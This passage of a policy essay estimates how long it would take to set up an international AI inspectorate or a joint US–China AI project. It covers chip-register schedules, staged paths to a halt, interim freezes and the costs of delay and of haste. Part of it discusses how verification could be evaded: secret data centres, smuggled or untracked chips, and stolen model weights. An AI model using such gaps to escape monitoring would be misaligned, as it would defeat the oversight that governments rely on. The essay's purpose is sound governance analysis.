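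If the two governments made no preparations until the text took effect, the inspectorate would begin its first full set of inspections after 15 months at best (9 + 0 + 6) and 68 at worst (35 + 9 + 24). This assumes that work on the register, recruitment and equipment proceeds in parallel. If all three began on the first day of negotiations instead, inspections could begin as soon as the text took effect, after 9 to 44 months. With a decision in January 2027, they could begin between October 2027 and September 2030. Small clusters would come under full control later.

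Early preparation saves six months in the fast case and two years in the slow one, but it can't shorten the negotiation, which takes most of the time in both. Even the fast case would finish after several of the dates Lifland and colleagues predict.

The equipment estimate could be wrong in either direction. Six months is only enough time for crude methods, such as sealing chips or slowing the connections between them. The anonymous summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) attributes to the group an estimate of one to two years for better verification technology, and the long estimate matches the upper end of that range. The researchers who studied chips that could resist a determined state expected to need more than two years.

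Plan A also shows how quickly a timetable can go out of date. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents the plan, came out in July 2026. In it, American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have companies in several countries scale up slowly under a verified deal between the major powers. By November, the project expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, which left little of the time it had imagined governments would have to build the system.

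### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed schedule for the chip register. Their schedule starts with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips and can be used to break the limits fastest.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Deadline for monitoring | Time the cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Up to 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Up to 12 days |
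| More than 100 | Day 100 | Up to 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | Up to 2 years |

The times in the last column are for the smallest cluster in each range, using the faster number format that Scher and colleagues assume. The deadlines are based on these times, because authorities have to find a cluster before it could finish a forbidden run that started on day 1. A cluster of 5,000 chips could finish in about two and a half days, a week before its deadline, so the deadlines are early enough only for the smallest clusters in each range.

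The schedule also assumes that nobody starts early, but a company that expected an agreement might rush to finish its next model. The schedule conflicts with the draft agreement too, which gives states 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen chips. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest of these clusters, and negotiators should change the draft to allow that long.

Meeting the first deadline would require months of work beforehand. Scher and colleagues want governments, before the agreement takes effect, to track every cluster above 1,000 chips, prepare buildings for the chips that have to move, and train the staff. On day 1, inspectors would go to the big data centres to prevent anyone from removing chips, while aircraft kept watch. In the following days, they would visit places with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters, to check for secret data centres.

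Most of this preparation needs no treaty. Besides searching for chips, a government can test power meters in a willing company's data centre, set up an incident team and decide not to build secret facilities of its own. Scher and colleagues also suggest pilot projects that look for data centres in public satellite images. These would train people in the skill the inspectorate needs most at first.

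Other steps have to wait. Inspectors can't supervise the movement of small clusters until they know where the clusters are, and they can't safely approve a training run until they have the equipment to distinguish it from a forbidden one. Foreign inspectors also need legal permission to enter private buildings, which a preparatory team can't grant itself.

### A timetable for a joint project

A joint project takes longer because its founders have to agree on who owns and controls it. The short estimate for the first two steps comes from Intelsat and the long one from CERN. The estimates for the other steps are again guesses.

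| Step | Short estimate | Long estimate | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on shares, votes and sites | 24 months | 37 months | A decision to share control |
| Bring the treaty into force | None | 15 months | An agreed text |
| Secure the data centres against foreign states | 12 months | 36 months | Money, but no treaty |
| Sign contracts and transfer staff | 6 months | 18 months | A project with the legal power to hire |
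| Move model weights and training methods | 1 month | 6 months | Secure sites and vetted staff |

If companies began to secure their data centres immediately, the project could start work in 31 to 76 months, between August 2029 and May 2033. If they waited for the treaty, it could start in 37 to 94 months. Moving the weights before the sites are secure would save some time but would be a terrible idea, because it would put every company's best models in one place where a foreign intelligence service could steal them.

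The founders could shorten this by choosing a contractor before they signed, as Comsat did. Forethought argues for a small founding group, partly because it would agree faster, and for settling permanent arrangements later. Both ideas would help, but even on the short estimates, a joint project would be ready nearly two years after an inspectorate. If the early AI forecasts are right, governments can't rely on a joint project to produce the slowdown, because they would need the slowdown first to have time to set up the project.

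### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues know that governments won't agree to a halt right away. An appendix to their paper describes how the two powers might build up to one. They call this path hypothetical, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

| Stage | What happens | What it would deliver by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders rule out some uses of AI, promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and begin tracking chips | Some protection against cyberattacks and a rough map of the chips |
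| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and data centres, and announce very large training runs in advance | Fewer false alarms, and figures that inspectors could later check |
| 3 | They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing | Procedures and equipment that both sides have tried |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | The halt |
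| 5 | Countries work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power | Better preparation for advanced AI, whoever builds it |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence using those solutions | The benefits of the technology, if the solutions work |

The early stages are worth having even if the later ones never happen. For instance, if governments gave advance notice of training runs, each side could check the other's notices against its own satellite data, and a government that had announced its runs honestly for two years would be easier to believe. The new US–China incident channel already belongs to the second stage.

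The weakness is that AI development doesn't slow down until stage 4. If the first three stages took as long as the inspectorate's negotiation and entry into force, development would continue at full speed for 9 to 44 months. Yearly reports would also be badly out of date. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between reports.

The two governments could fix part of this by moving a limited freeze into stage 2. They would already have to agree on a size above which they announce training runs, and for a trial period they could agree not to start any run above it. This would be a much bigger political step than announcing runs, but it would not require new technology.

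### What could stand in for a finished body

The 1958 pause in nuclear testing is the clearest example of a freeze during talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November while they negotiated in Geneva. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Then the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests that it had clearly prepared in advance, and the United States followed within weeks.

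An AI freeze could fail in the same way, with one side using the pause to prepare a bigger training run. Still, three years would be a long time in AI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. The freeze should cover only runs so large that national intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing them, because a lower limit would bind only honest companies. Security work should accompany the freeze, or the side with weaker defences could have its best model stolen during the talks.

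A bilateral inspection arrangement would be stronger. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty created a commission for disputes but no international inspectorate, because each side sent its own officials to inspect the other. The United States and China could do the same with a few dozen data centres. Small teams from each country would live near the other's largest sites, check the seals and meters, and report home. Other countries would have to trust the results, so the arrangement would suit the first year or two better than the long run.

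National regulators could also check one another. Each government would license its own developers and let foreign officials audit its licensing, much as aviation authorities review each other's safety systems. This requires capable regulators. Mother Jones reports that METR has access to AI companies only at their discretion and is far less independent than bank examiners. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. If investigating one company takes four people 11 weeks, a regulator could examine ten companies four times a year with about 40 full-time investigators. Any government should be able to afford that, but it would need laws that forbid companies to redact what the regulator sees.

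These three arrangements work best together. A freeze can begin within weeks, bilateral inspection within months, and audits between regulators once the regulators exist. A permanent body could then take over people and procedures that already work, as the OPCW did with inspectors from its preparatory commission.

### What delay costs

Each month of delay adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, and the number of chips is already uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The upper figure is more than four times the Oxford blueprint's total for all known Chinese clusters.

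Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary. The other 1.5% of the blueprint's American and Chinese totals is almost 20,000 H100s. At half speed, these could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours, though they would need more than three years for 10^27. If the stock of chips doubled every year and inspectors missed the same share, the number of hidden chips would double too. Both sides also have to believe the first count. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that even a supposedly trustless system relies on the original declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

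Some of these chips may end up in places that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them once they understood how AI could increase their power. An early agreement could ban such facilities before any government had built one, whereas a later agreement might have to persuade a government to admit that it already had one.

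Better algorithms also make smaller clusters dangerous. Newer studies disagree about the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, put many benchmarks on a common scale and found gains higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many gains appear only at large scale, and that progress for small models has been far slower than assumed. If so, clusters of sixteen chips are becoming dangerous more slowly than the threefold figure suggests.

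METR's finding suggests the opposite for the frontier. Suppose effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. If Anthropic's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then a speedup from 15 to 29 points a year means effective compute now grows by a factor of 12^(29/15), or about 120, each year. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms would have to supply a 30-fold gain.

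| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for 1,600 chips to match today's 10^24 run, one year from now | Time for 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 5 days | 16 months |
| 30-fold | 11 hours | 7 weeks |

The 30-fold figure comes from a rough calculation using one company's partly secret data. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.1 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives about a fourfold gain. Anthropic's methods may also need far more than sixteen chips to work, and other developers don't have those methods yet. Still, the calculation shows why a limit that looks safe at the start of talks may be unsafe by the time they end.

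Other developers could steal those methods. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against today's AI agents. If a freeze began after such a theft, both countries would have the dangerous system, and everyone would have it if the weights were published.

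Governments may also learn about such a system late. The AI Security Institute's letter warns that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. If governments wait until an alarming product is released to put their plan into action, they could start months late.

### What haste costs

A body that governments create in a hurry may limit the wrong thing. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American reasoning models on many tests but was trained with less than half that much compute. The EU can correct for this because it can also designate models below the threshold, but a fixed number in an international treaty might have been much harder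 to change.

Training compute could become the wrong quantity to measure. Models now give better answers when they compute for longer during use, and Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their limits might stop working. A body with hundreds of inspectors counting training operations would have a strong incentive to keep treating those operations as what mattered.

The opposite error is to forbid too much. If Naam is right about how AI performs in real work, a strict halt in 2027 might delay useful medicines and software for years without preventing any imminent disaster. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience people for almost no benefit. Governments would also be slower to respond to a real threat after a false alarm on this scale.

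Haste can also lock in bad voting rules, which would be as hard for later members to change as the size of the IAEA's board.

The most urgent steps are also the ones that governments would regret least. A register of chips, trained inspectors and secure data centres would be useful whatever limits governments later choose. The training threshold and the voting rules are most likely to be wrong, so the first agreement should state them briefly and make them easy to revise. A freeze on the largest training runs, with a review every six months and the right to leave at short notice, would do little harm if the early forecasts turned out to be wrong, whereas a permanent research ban written in the same few weeks could do damage for decades.
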